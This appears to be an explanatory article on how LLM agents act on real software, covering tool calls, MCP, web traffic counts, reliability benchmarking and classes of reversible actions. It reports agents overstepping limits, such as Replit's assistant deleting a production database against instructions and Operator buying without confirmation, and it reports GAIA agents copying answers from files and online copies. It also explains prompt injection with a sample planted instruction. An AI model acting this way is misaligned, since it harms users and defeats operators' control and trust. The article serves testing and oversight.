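# LLM agents that act on real software: reliability and oversight

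## How language models came to operate software, and how common it is

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent can send an email as well as draft it, and it can also change database records, edit files and spend money. An agent's operator is the person or organization that deploys it and is responsible for it. A service is the software an agent acts on, such as a mail system, an online shop or a cloud provider. Most services are older than agents, and their designers expected the user to be either a person at a screen or ordinary code, which, unlike an agent, does the same thing each time it runs.

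*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the change in three stages. Early chatbots retrieved information and altered nothing. Then came agents that perform simple tasks while a person supervises them. In the last stage, which was still mostly ahead when the paper appeared, agents interact with services and with one another, and people check on them only occasionally.

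### How an agent acts

A user might ask an assistant with access to their mail to send the quarterly figures to their boss. The program around the model passes it this request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one function and fills in its arguments. The first call might search the address book. The program parses the call, sends the matching request to the mail service and adds the service's reply to the model's input. The model uses the reply to generate its next call, this time to send a message with a given recipient and body. The loop continues until the model writes an answer to the user instead of another call.

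The model only produces text and does not interact with the mail service directly. The surrounding program turns some of that text into effects, which are changes outside the agent. Revealing information to other people counts as an effect.

These requests go through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The program attaches a credential to show the service which user it is acting for. Some services issue an API key, a long secret string that works as a password for programs. Others use OAuth, in which the user logs in once and the service gives the program a token that represents the user's permission. Anyone who holds the key or token can act as the user, within the limits the service has set for it. Some agents operate a web browser or a whole computer with mouse clicks and keystrokes, as a person would, instead of using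 an API.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for describing tools to agents and letting agents call them, which saves developers from writing a new connection for every pairing of agent and service. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes an MCP server as a lightweight program that offers one or more tools to agents in this standard form. Stein sorts the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

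A model receives everything as text, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on, and prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or email, such as "forward the latest invoice to this address", and the agent reads them during its task and follows them as though they came from the user. Stein points out that the attack works only if the agent encounters the text, which is more likely if it browses the open web, and has a tool that can carry out the instructions. Stein cites cases in which criminals met both conditions and got agents to transfer cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

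### The missing click

In the running example in *GoEx*, a user asks a mail assistant to send an important email to the boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, with no attacker involved. This produces no error in the agent loop, because the tool call is well formed, the address exists, and the credential is valid. The mail service reports success, and the model passes that report on to the user.

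In a mail program made for people, the user looks over the recipient and the text before pressing Send. This routine step is a safeguard, since it both checks the message and authorises it. An API request skips this step, and the mail service cannot detect that because its designers assumed that a person, or code with a clear specification, had already decided what to send. The assistant may also have queried a database, browsed the web and filtered notifications before sending the message, but the user sees only the final result.

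An operator can remove the danger by giving the agent no credentials, as Patil and colleagues note, but then the agent cannot do the job. They proposed that people check the results after an action has run, with safeguards that let them undo the action and limit the possible damage.

They worked on the problem because, they wrote, it was "no longer science fiction to imagine" that many interactions on the internet would take place between LLM-powered systems. They had in mind personal assistants that manage a schedule across several applications, agents inside companies that handle database queries and routine administration, and agents that connect users to outside services such as Slack or Gmail. They gave no dates or numbers, so the forecast is hard to refute and fairly hard to confirm.

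Patil and colleagues also named five difficulties, of which delay has the widest effects. Ordinary software tends to report a fault immediately, with an error message that can trigger a recovery routine. If an agent emails the wrong person figures meant for the user's boss, no error appears. The first sign of trouble may be a puzzled reply two days later, and by then the user may have done more work on the assumption that the boss has the figures. Checking single actions may not help much either, because they expected success or failure to show mainly in aggregate, where causes are hard to identify. For instance, an agent that grants refunds could make a reasonable-looking decision in every case and still give away far too much in a month.

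LLM agents are also harder to test than ordinary software. Developers normally rely on unit tests, which give one component a fixed input and compare its output with the expected one, and integration tests, which do the same for several components together. These tests are still worth running on an agent, but passing them is weaker evidence that it will work correctly, because an LLM can respond to the same input in different ways, and an outside provider may change its model even when the operator's code stays the same. Patil and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a fixed set of tests to cover all of an agent's potential behaviour.

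Variable latency is a problem mainly for systems with hard deadlines. A model generates its answer piece by piece, so long answers take longer than short ones, and these systems cannot plan around that. It hardly matters for an assistant that sorts mail. Exposed credentials are a serious risk even for that assistant, because it has to act on the user's accounts, the model often runs on another company's machines, and the user no longer controls a secret once it enters the model's input.

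### How far the forecast has come true

On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had passed humans online for the first time, and he attributed this to the growth of agent traffic. Cloudflare delivers and protects websites for their owners, and more than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report by Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The Indian Express gave the split as 57.5% of web requests from bots and 42.5% from people. This figure is very weak evidence that the forecast has come true, even though it seems to match it.

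The first problem is that the bot share depends on which requests are counted. PPC Land gives almost the same number, 57.4%, but specifies that it covers requests for HTML, the main text document of a web page. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts bots at only about a third of all requests, with 34.8% in June and 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The difference is probably because a person's browser also fetches each page's images, fonts and scripts, while many bots fetch only the HTML. TechnologyChecker's article is a vendor's blog post, but it uses Cloudflare's public data and identifies each query, so readers can repeat them.

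The claim that this was the "first time in history" is also doubtful. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson) reports that non-AI bots alone made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, while people made about 43%. Prince found almost the same human share seventeen months later, though the two figures are comparable only if Cloudflare sorted the traffic the same way in both years. In between, the human share had risen, to 47% in early December. Thales, a French company that sells data protection, dates the crossover to 2023, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Prince conceded that the data was "a bit messy", and *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron) notes readings of 56% and 62% within a single week.

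Most of these bots are not agents. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* distinguishes three kinds of AI bot, drawing on descriptions from Cloudflare and Fastly, another content delivery company. Crawlers collect pages in bulk for search indexes or model training. Fetchers retrieve a page because someone has just asked an assistant a question. Agents carry out multi-step tasks. The 57.5% figure includes all three, along with uptime monitors, security scanners and malicious scripts. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but they also report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 served AI training. In TechnologyChecker's third-quarter figures, visits in response to a user's request made up 3.66% of AI crawling.

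Agent traffic did not grow steadily in the months before the announcement. PPC Land reports that it fell by 4.3% in May 2026, according to data from HUMAN Security, a firm that detects bots for websites. Akamai, another content delivery company, recorded a decline in December 2025, while AI bot traffic as a whole grew 1.42 times. A large and rising bot share is good for Cloudflare's business, because the company sells bot management and has built a system that lets publishers charge crawlers for access.

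The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of actions. In an example that Thubron repeats, Prince compares a person who visits five websites to choose a camera with an agent that visits 5,000 for the same purpose. The agent may not change anything in those 5,000 visits, whereas a single request to a bank can empty an account.

Better numbers come from companies that try to count agents separately, though they too sell protection against bots. HUMAN Security's *The CISO’s Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* divides the AI traffic of 2025 into training crawlers (67.5%), scrapers that pull specific data for live AI features (31.9%) and agents (about 1.7%). Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, an often-reported figure that is so large mostly because the traffic began near zero. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports an estimate by HUMAN's Solomon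 that agents make up about 2% of all the online traffic the firm observes. This is hard to reconcile with agents being 1.7% of AI traffic alone, so one of the two figures is probably based on a looser definition, but both are small.

A newer count by DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN, gave a similar result. It recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI bots in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Agentic browsers, which are browsers steered by an agent, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the AI bot requests in an average month of that quarter. That was nearly five times the August figure, and a third of the September requests came from Muse, a personal agent from Meta that became fully available only on September 22, so the share could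 be quite different by the end of the year. All such counts are too low by an unknown amount, because detectors can miss an agent that browses the way a person does, as Osmonbekov notes.

On the web, agents mostly read pages. HUMAN Security sorts agent requests by the kind of page they reach. The table compares its counts for April 2026, from its monthly series, with those for August, from its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026).

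| Kind of page | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product listings, articles, searches | 69.6% | 80% |
| User account | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| Login | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Checkout and payment | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Content engagement | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Other | 4.8% | 3% |

Login, account and payment pages now make up a smaller share of agent traffic, but total agent traffic grew by 27% in August alone, so the number of purchases may well have risen. These figures count page visits, so an agent that opens a checkout page and gives up counts the same as one that pays. DataDome's sample of Muse traffic has the same weakness. In that sample, 8.9% of requests reached login, payment, account, cart or form pages. Forms accounted for four-fifths of those requests, which at least suggests that some agents were there to write something.

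Counts of website visits miss agents that edit files on a programmer's computer or query a company's own database. Stein comes closer to measuring this activity by tracking 177,436 tools on public MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026, using download counts for 3,854 of the servers as a measure of use. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. This seems to conflict with HUMAN's table, partly because 90% of the downloads were for software development, where agents are expected to change files. The growth also came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Stein counts a tool for clicking the mouse as an action tool, but if HUMAN's figures are any guide, an agent with a browser makes most of its requests to look things up, so the 65% probably overstates how often agents change things. Download counts also don't show whether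 an agent ever called a tool, and they leave out the private servers that companies run for themselves. Most action tools are for work of moderate consequence, such as editing documents. Stein singles out financial transactions as an exception because the tools for them are spreading fast and mistakes are expensive.

Agent use varies widely between services. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe says agents issue 70% of the commands that fetch its data through an API. Across the whole economy, the research firm PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that could plausibly go to them. Its analyst Rudy Yang attributes the gap to payments and liability, which nobody has yet worked out for agents.

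Patil and colleagues forecast interactions with an LLM at both ends, but these counts cover only the sender. They don't show whether the shop, mail system or database that responded also used an LLM.

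## Measuring how reliably an agent acts

Developers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results, to measure how often an agent does its work correctly. The agent attempts every task once, and its accuracy is the share it completes. Accuracy is useful for comparing models, but an operator deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds also needs to know whether it fails on the same requests every time, how well it handles a service outage, and how much damage its failures do.

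### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose two agents each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. The first has an 80% chance of success on every request, so it may deny a valid claim and then approve it when the customer asks again. The second always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the others, which might be the ones that involve two currencies. The second is much easier to manage, because its operator can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person.

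Telling these agents apart requires running each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who has an agent write ten versions of a fix and keeps the one that works. It is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because every run pays out real money and nobody can pick the best run afterward.

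The first agent has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, while the second stays at 0.80 however often it runs. The order reverses on pass@5, where the first agent scores above 0.999 because it almost never fails five times in a row, and the second still scores 0.80.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called outcome consistency. An agent's score is the average of (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 if each task's runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly, so the first refund agent gets 0.36 and the second gets 1. An agent that fails every time also gets 1, so the score is only useful alongside the agent's accuracy.

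With few runs, luck makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The first refund agent will succeed five times out of five on about a third of its tasks, and on those it looks the same as the second. Its expected score from five runs is 0.49 instead of 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still have an expected score of 0.20.

### Long tasks and large numbers

An agent's chance of failing also grows with the number of steps in a task. If a task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%.

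This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never get fixed. Real errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong on that request, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its error rate is still 1% per step on average, yet it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in the few tasks it misunderstands. Fixing mistakes also raises the completion rate. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes completes as many tasks as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none.

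The simple calculation overestimates reliability when one error makes the next more likely. An agent that saves the wrong customer number in its notes will use it in every later call. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, which became erratic in long conversations after its launch in 2023, until Microsoft limited their length. They list how quickly errors accumulate over longer tasks as an open research question, so the 61% illustrates the risk of long tasks but doesn't predict how reliable any particular agent will be.

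Even if every task is short, rare errors add up over many actions. If an agent makes one destructive error per 100,000 actions, such as deleting the wrong customer's records, an operator whose agents perform a million actions a day can expect ten of these errors daily. A test before release will almost certainly miss an error that rare. A statistical rule of thumb is that n independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. It would take 300,000 flawless actions to show that the agent makes fewer than one such error per 100,000. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

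### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University were responding to incidents in which agents that had seemed capable in testing failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries assess dangerous equipment, and found the same four concerns in all of them.

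Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence helps users tell when it will fail. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The study uses the word narrowly and leaves out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. The researchers measured the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

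| Dimension | Metric | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p−1)², averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
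| Consistency | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
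| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each task that has one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

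The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. The average excludes safety because including it would still give a good score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent does customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, changes bookings and issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. τ-bench is much closer than GAIA to the work of an agent that acts on real services.

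Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, some tasks took place on dates that had already passed, and in some the "correct" solution was to cancel a flight that the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

Every model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where that setting was available. At zero, the remaining variation comes mostly from the computers that run the model, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is.

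They then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times. They used fault injection, which means making parts of a system fail on purpose. A wrapper around the tools triggered a fault on each call with a probability of 0.2. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% were server errors, 20% were rejections for sending too many requests, 15% were network failures, and 10% were incomplete, garbled or empty replies. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged safety by searching the record of each run for errors and broken rules.

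### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's final scores, accuracy averaged across both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The group saw small gains from the newest models on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

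Part of this contrast comes from how the score works. The least accurate agent on the tracker already has a robustness of 0.92, and the agent with the best overall reliability has 0.94, so a third of the score had almost no room to rise. Weak agents also get a high outcome consistency because they keep failing. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on it, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 with an accuracy of 71.1%. The individual metrics are more useful to an operator than the overall score.

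The next table gives some of them for τ-bench, using Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for the OpenAI model.

| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
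| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models, which seems a little harsh for the newest ones on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 there, well above the 0.49 expected of an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, so most of its failures repeat, like those of the second refund agent. It is less consistent on open-ended work; Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA.

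Agents were more consistent across runs in the types of action they chose than in the order they performed them. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. An agent can vary the order and still get the right result, but its work is then harder to audit and undo. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

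Resource use on GAIA also varied a lot. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.69, meaning the standard deviation of its costs on identical tasks was about 37% of the mean. An operator with a fixed budget has to plan for this variation.

Agents look less reliable in tests on office work than on τ-bench. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine enterprise tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 36%, and most of the rest were in the teens or below. Even on Toloka's most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would have a pass^5 of 8%, far below 52%, so these failures are probably also mostly repeatable. If so, the operator can look for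 the tasks the agent gets wrong and avoid assigning them to it.

Nearly all models scored close to 1 on robustness to faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that they handle technical failures gracefully. But the test was milder than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the agent sees an error only if all three retries fail. That happens for about one fault in ten, so at a fault rate of 20% the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. The pseudocode also never sends a call to the service if it fails for good. The test therefore omits a more dangerous situation, in which a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so an agent that retries pays twice.

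Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than the faults did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a prompt robustness of 0.69, meaning it lost nearly a third of its accuracy when the questions were reworded in casual language. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, at 0.88. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, and the researchers suggest that this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On an open-ended question, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search, and every later step builds on the mistake.

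Calibration improved in newer models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. However, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. The four Gemini models in the table score at most about 0.05 above their accuracy, so much of their apparent progress in calibration could come from succeeding more often while reporting the same high confidence.

Discrimination matters more to an operator who wants a person to check the doubtful cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.52 on τ-bench. On GAIA, the Gemini models got worse, from 0.77 for 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 scores higher on τ-bench, at 0.72. But when Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents could raise their accuracy by skipping the tasks they were least confident about, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to do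 so on τ-bench.

Newer models broke fewer rules. The judge checked for changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and cases where the customer persuaded the agent to break a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. GPT-5.5 has a combined safety score of 0.96, but it still broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the tracker's figures for τ-bench are less reassuring. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, between medium and high. The averages for the four Gemini models ranged from 0.25 to 0.73. Each model had so few violations that one bad case can shift its average a lot.

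### Limits of the study, and an objection

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are few even for customer service. The researchers used only one scaffold (the program around the model) for each benchmark, and the same model could behave quite differently in another, such as a commercial coding product. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which can make mistakes, and the researchers have not yet checked them against human judgments. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the tracker has no scores for models released after May 2026.

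The study also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. The first version of the outcome consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task whose five runs didn't all agree, until four readers pointed out the mistake. On GAIA, the agents could open a file that contained the correct answer and could tell from file paths which benchmark they were on. In many cases they went straight to copies of the answers online. The scaffold also lacked a component for reading Excel files, so the agents failed every task that included one. The group fixed all of these problems before it published the final scores.

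Accuracy is not the only thing worth tracking, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that this will probably remain so because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

The tracker supports this reply. Three agents with 50% to 53% accuracy have outcome consistency scores of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash differ in accuracy by about one percentage point on τ-bench, but their discrimination scores are 0.72 and 0.52. The objection still has some merit, because the six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. An operator who knows only two models' accuracy should pick the more accurate one and then test it.

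### Testing an agent before release

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for agents in general, because a general agent may meet any website, tool or request. The calculation is easier for a company that deploys an agent for, say, airline refunds, because the company knows roughly what the agent will meet and can decide for itself what counts as a failure.

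The following procedure adapts the study's methods to a single agent and fills some of the gaps described above.

1. Write down what counts as a failure and under which conditions the agent has to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is meaningless without both of these and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes a correct result that the agent reached in a forbidden way, for example by skipping an identity check. If the agent lacks information and hands the case to a person, they count that as a success.

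2. Collect tasks from real work, including awkward ones, and set up a copy of the services with invented data so that nothing the agent does has real effects. Someone should solve each task by hand and confirm that the expected result follows the company's own rules. Store the expected results where the agent can't reach them.

3. Run each task at least five times with the model, prompt and settings that the agent will have in use. Compare the final state of the database with the expected one, since the agent's own report of success proves little. Calculate pass^5 as well as accuracy. Then sort the failures into tasks that fail every time, which the operator can exclude or fix, and tasks that fail now and then, which are harder to guard against.

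4. Repeat the tasks with reworded instructions, including short and sloppy ones taken from real customers if possible. Rename some fields and change some date formats too, because services do this without warning.

5. Inject faults that the agent actually sees. A rate of 20% is reasonable if no hidden retries absorb most of them. Include cases in which the action takes effect but the reply never arrives, and count duplicate payments, messages and bookings separately from failed tasks.

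6. Check the rules with ordinary code wherever possible. A few lines are enough to test whether a refund exceeds the price of the ticket or whether the identity check came before the account lookup. A language model can look for violations that code can't detect, but a person should read a sample of its verdicts. It should preferably be a different model from the agent's, because copies of one model tend to fail together, as Pan and colleagues point out.

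7. Ask the agent for its confidence after each run and compare successes with failures. If the failures don't have clearly lower confidence, the operator shouldn't use this number to decide which cases a person checks.

8. Estimate the damage at full volume. Suppose 100 tasks with five runs each produce no severe error. By the rule of thumb above, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60 severe errors a day for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks daily. The real uncertainty is larger, because five runs of the same task are not independent trials. No affordable test can rule out rare disasters, so protection against those has to come from limits on what the agent is able to do.

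It is best to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and to treat severe violations as a reason to stop the release, whatever the averages are. How high the marks should be depends mainly on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

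The results apply only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or policies and retesting whatever the change affects. The provider may also change the model, so a small part of the test is worth rerunning on a schedule.

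## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Tests measure how often an agent makes mistakes, but the damage from a mistake depends on the action. Anyone with an older copy of a draft can quickly restore a paragraph the agent wrongly deleted, but nobody can take back a customer list it emailed to a stranger. Before the agent starts work, an operator can identify which tools allow irreversible mistakes by asking what could be restored after each call, who could restore it, and until when.

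These questions are about calls that succeed, like the one in *GoEx* that sent a sensitive email to the wrong person.

### What exact restoration takes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for putting something back exactly as it was:

1. A version history or a copy made before the action contains the earlier state in full.
2. The agent or its operator already has permission to write that state back, without help from anyone else.
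3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's address. The log still contains the old address, but the operator may not have permission to edit the customer database, and a parcel may already be on its way to the wrong house.

An edit to a private file usually meets all three conditions if the service keeps old versions, so it is reversible. A mistaken charge to a customer's card is only compensable. A refund returns the money, but the customer went without it for a few days, and both transactions stay on the statement. A sent email is irreversible, because deleting the stored message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

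Whether a payment can be undone also depends on its direction. A shop can refund a wrong charge by itself, but if its agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop has to ask for the money back and may not get it.

Most reversible actions can be undone only for a limited time. A deleted file may stay in the trash for 30 days, and a hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday. The operator should write down these deadlines.

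Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it can do. A thank-you note to a customer can't be unsent, but it is almost always harmless. A wrong charge can leave a customer unable to pay the rent, even if the shop refunds it a week later. An operator needs to know both how reversible an action is and how harmful it could be before deciding whether an agent may do it alone.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents mid-task, distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but an agent restored to the moment before it sent an email has no record of sending it and may well send it again.

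### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs turned these distinctions into five Reversibility Classes. They also published a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Definition | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within the limits declared for the tool | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
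| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent's side can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
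| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. An operator can lower a tool's class for a deployment by recording a reason, but can't lower the class of a disclosure. For instance, a file edit can become R1 if the program saves the old version first. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class.

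The rule for notifications is open to dispute. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, but if a change merely triggers a notification, the class depends on the change alone. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even though every guest gets an email about it. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are R4 and only 15% are R1. This is discouraging for the idea in *GoEx* that people can check an agent's results afterward and undo the bad ones, since exact undo seems to be available for only a small minority of tools. However, these are percentages of tools, not calls, and most of a coding agent's calls might be edits to files that it can restore.

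The labels are also drafts written with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

Most of the disagreement was about the middle of the scale. For tools that the registry lists as R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for the three classes in between. Sufi confirmed only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 and moved the rest up, half of them to R2. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% match rate overstates the disagreement across the whole registry. Weighted by the size of each class, the rate would be about 74%.

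A coauthor's AI-assisted review is weak evidence, and some of its ratings were wrong too. For example, the AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. Still, the review gives little reason to trust any particular R1 label.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of MCP tools, reports a similar problem on a smaller scale. In a sample of 60 tools, all five disagreements over whether a tool was destructive concerned actions that the annotators judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. An operator who can't decide between two classes should pick the higher one.

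### MCP's own hints

Developers of MCP servers can already use four optional hints to describe how risky each tool is. The definitions below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, and the usage examples come from a post by the protocol's maintainers (2026).

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
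| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, and not just add them | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

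A client is the program that connects an agent to MCP servers. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as one that may make destructive changes and interact with outside systems or people.

None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but the first call erases the old price. An email tool isn't destructive in this sense because sending an email only adds a message, but nobody can take the message back.

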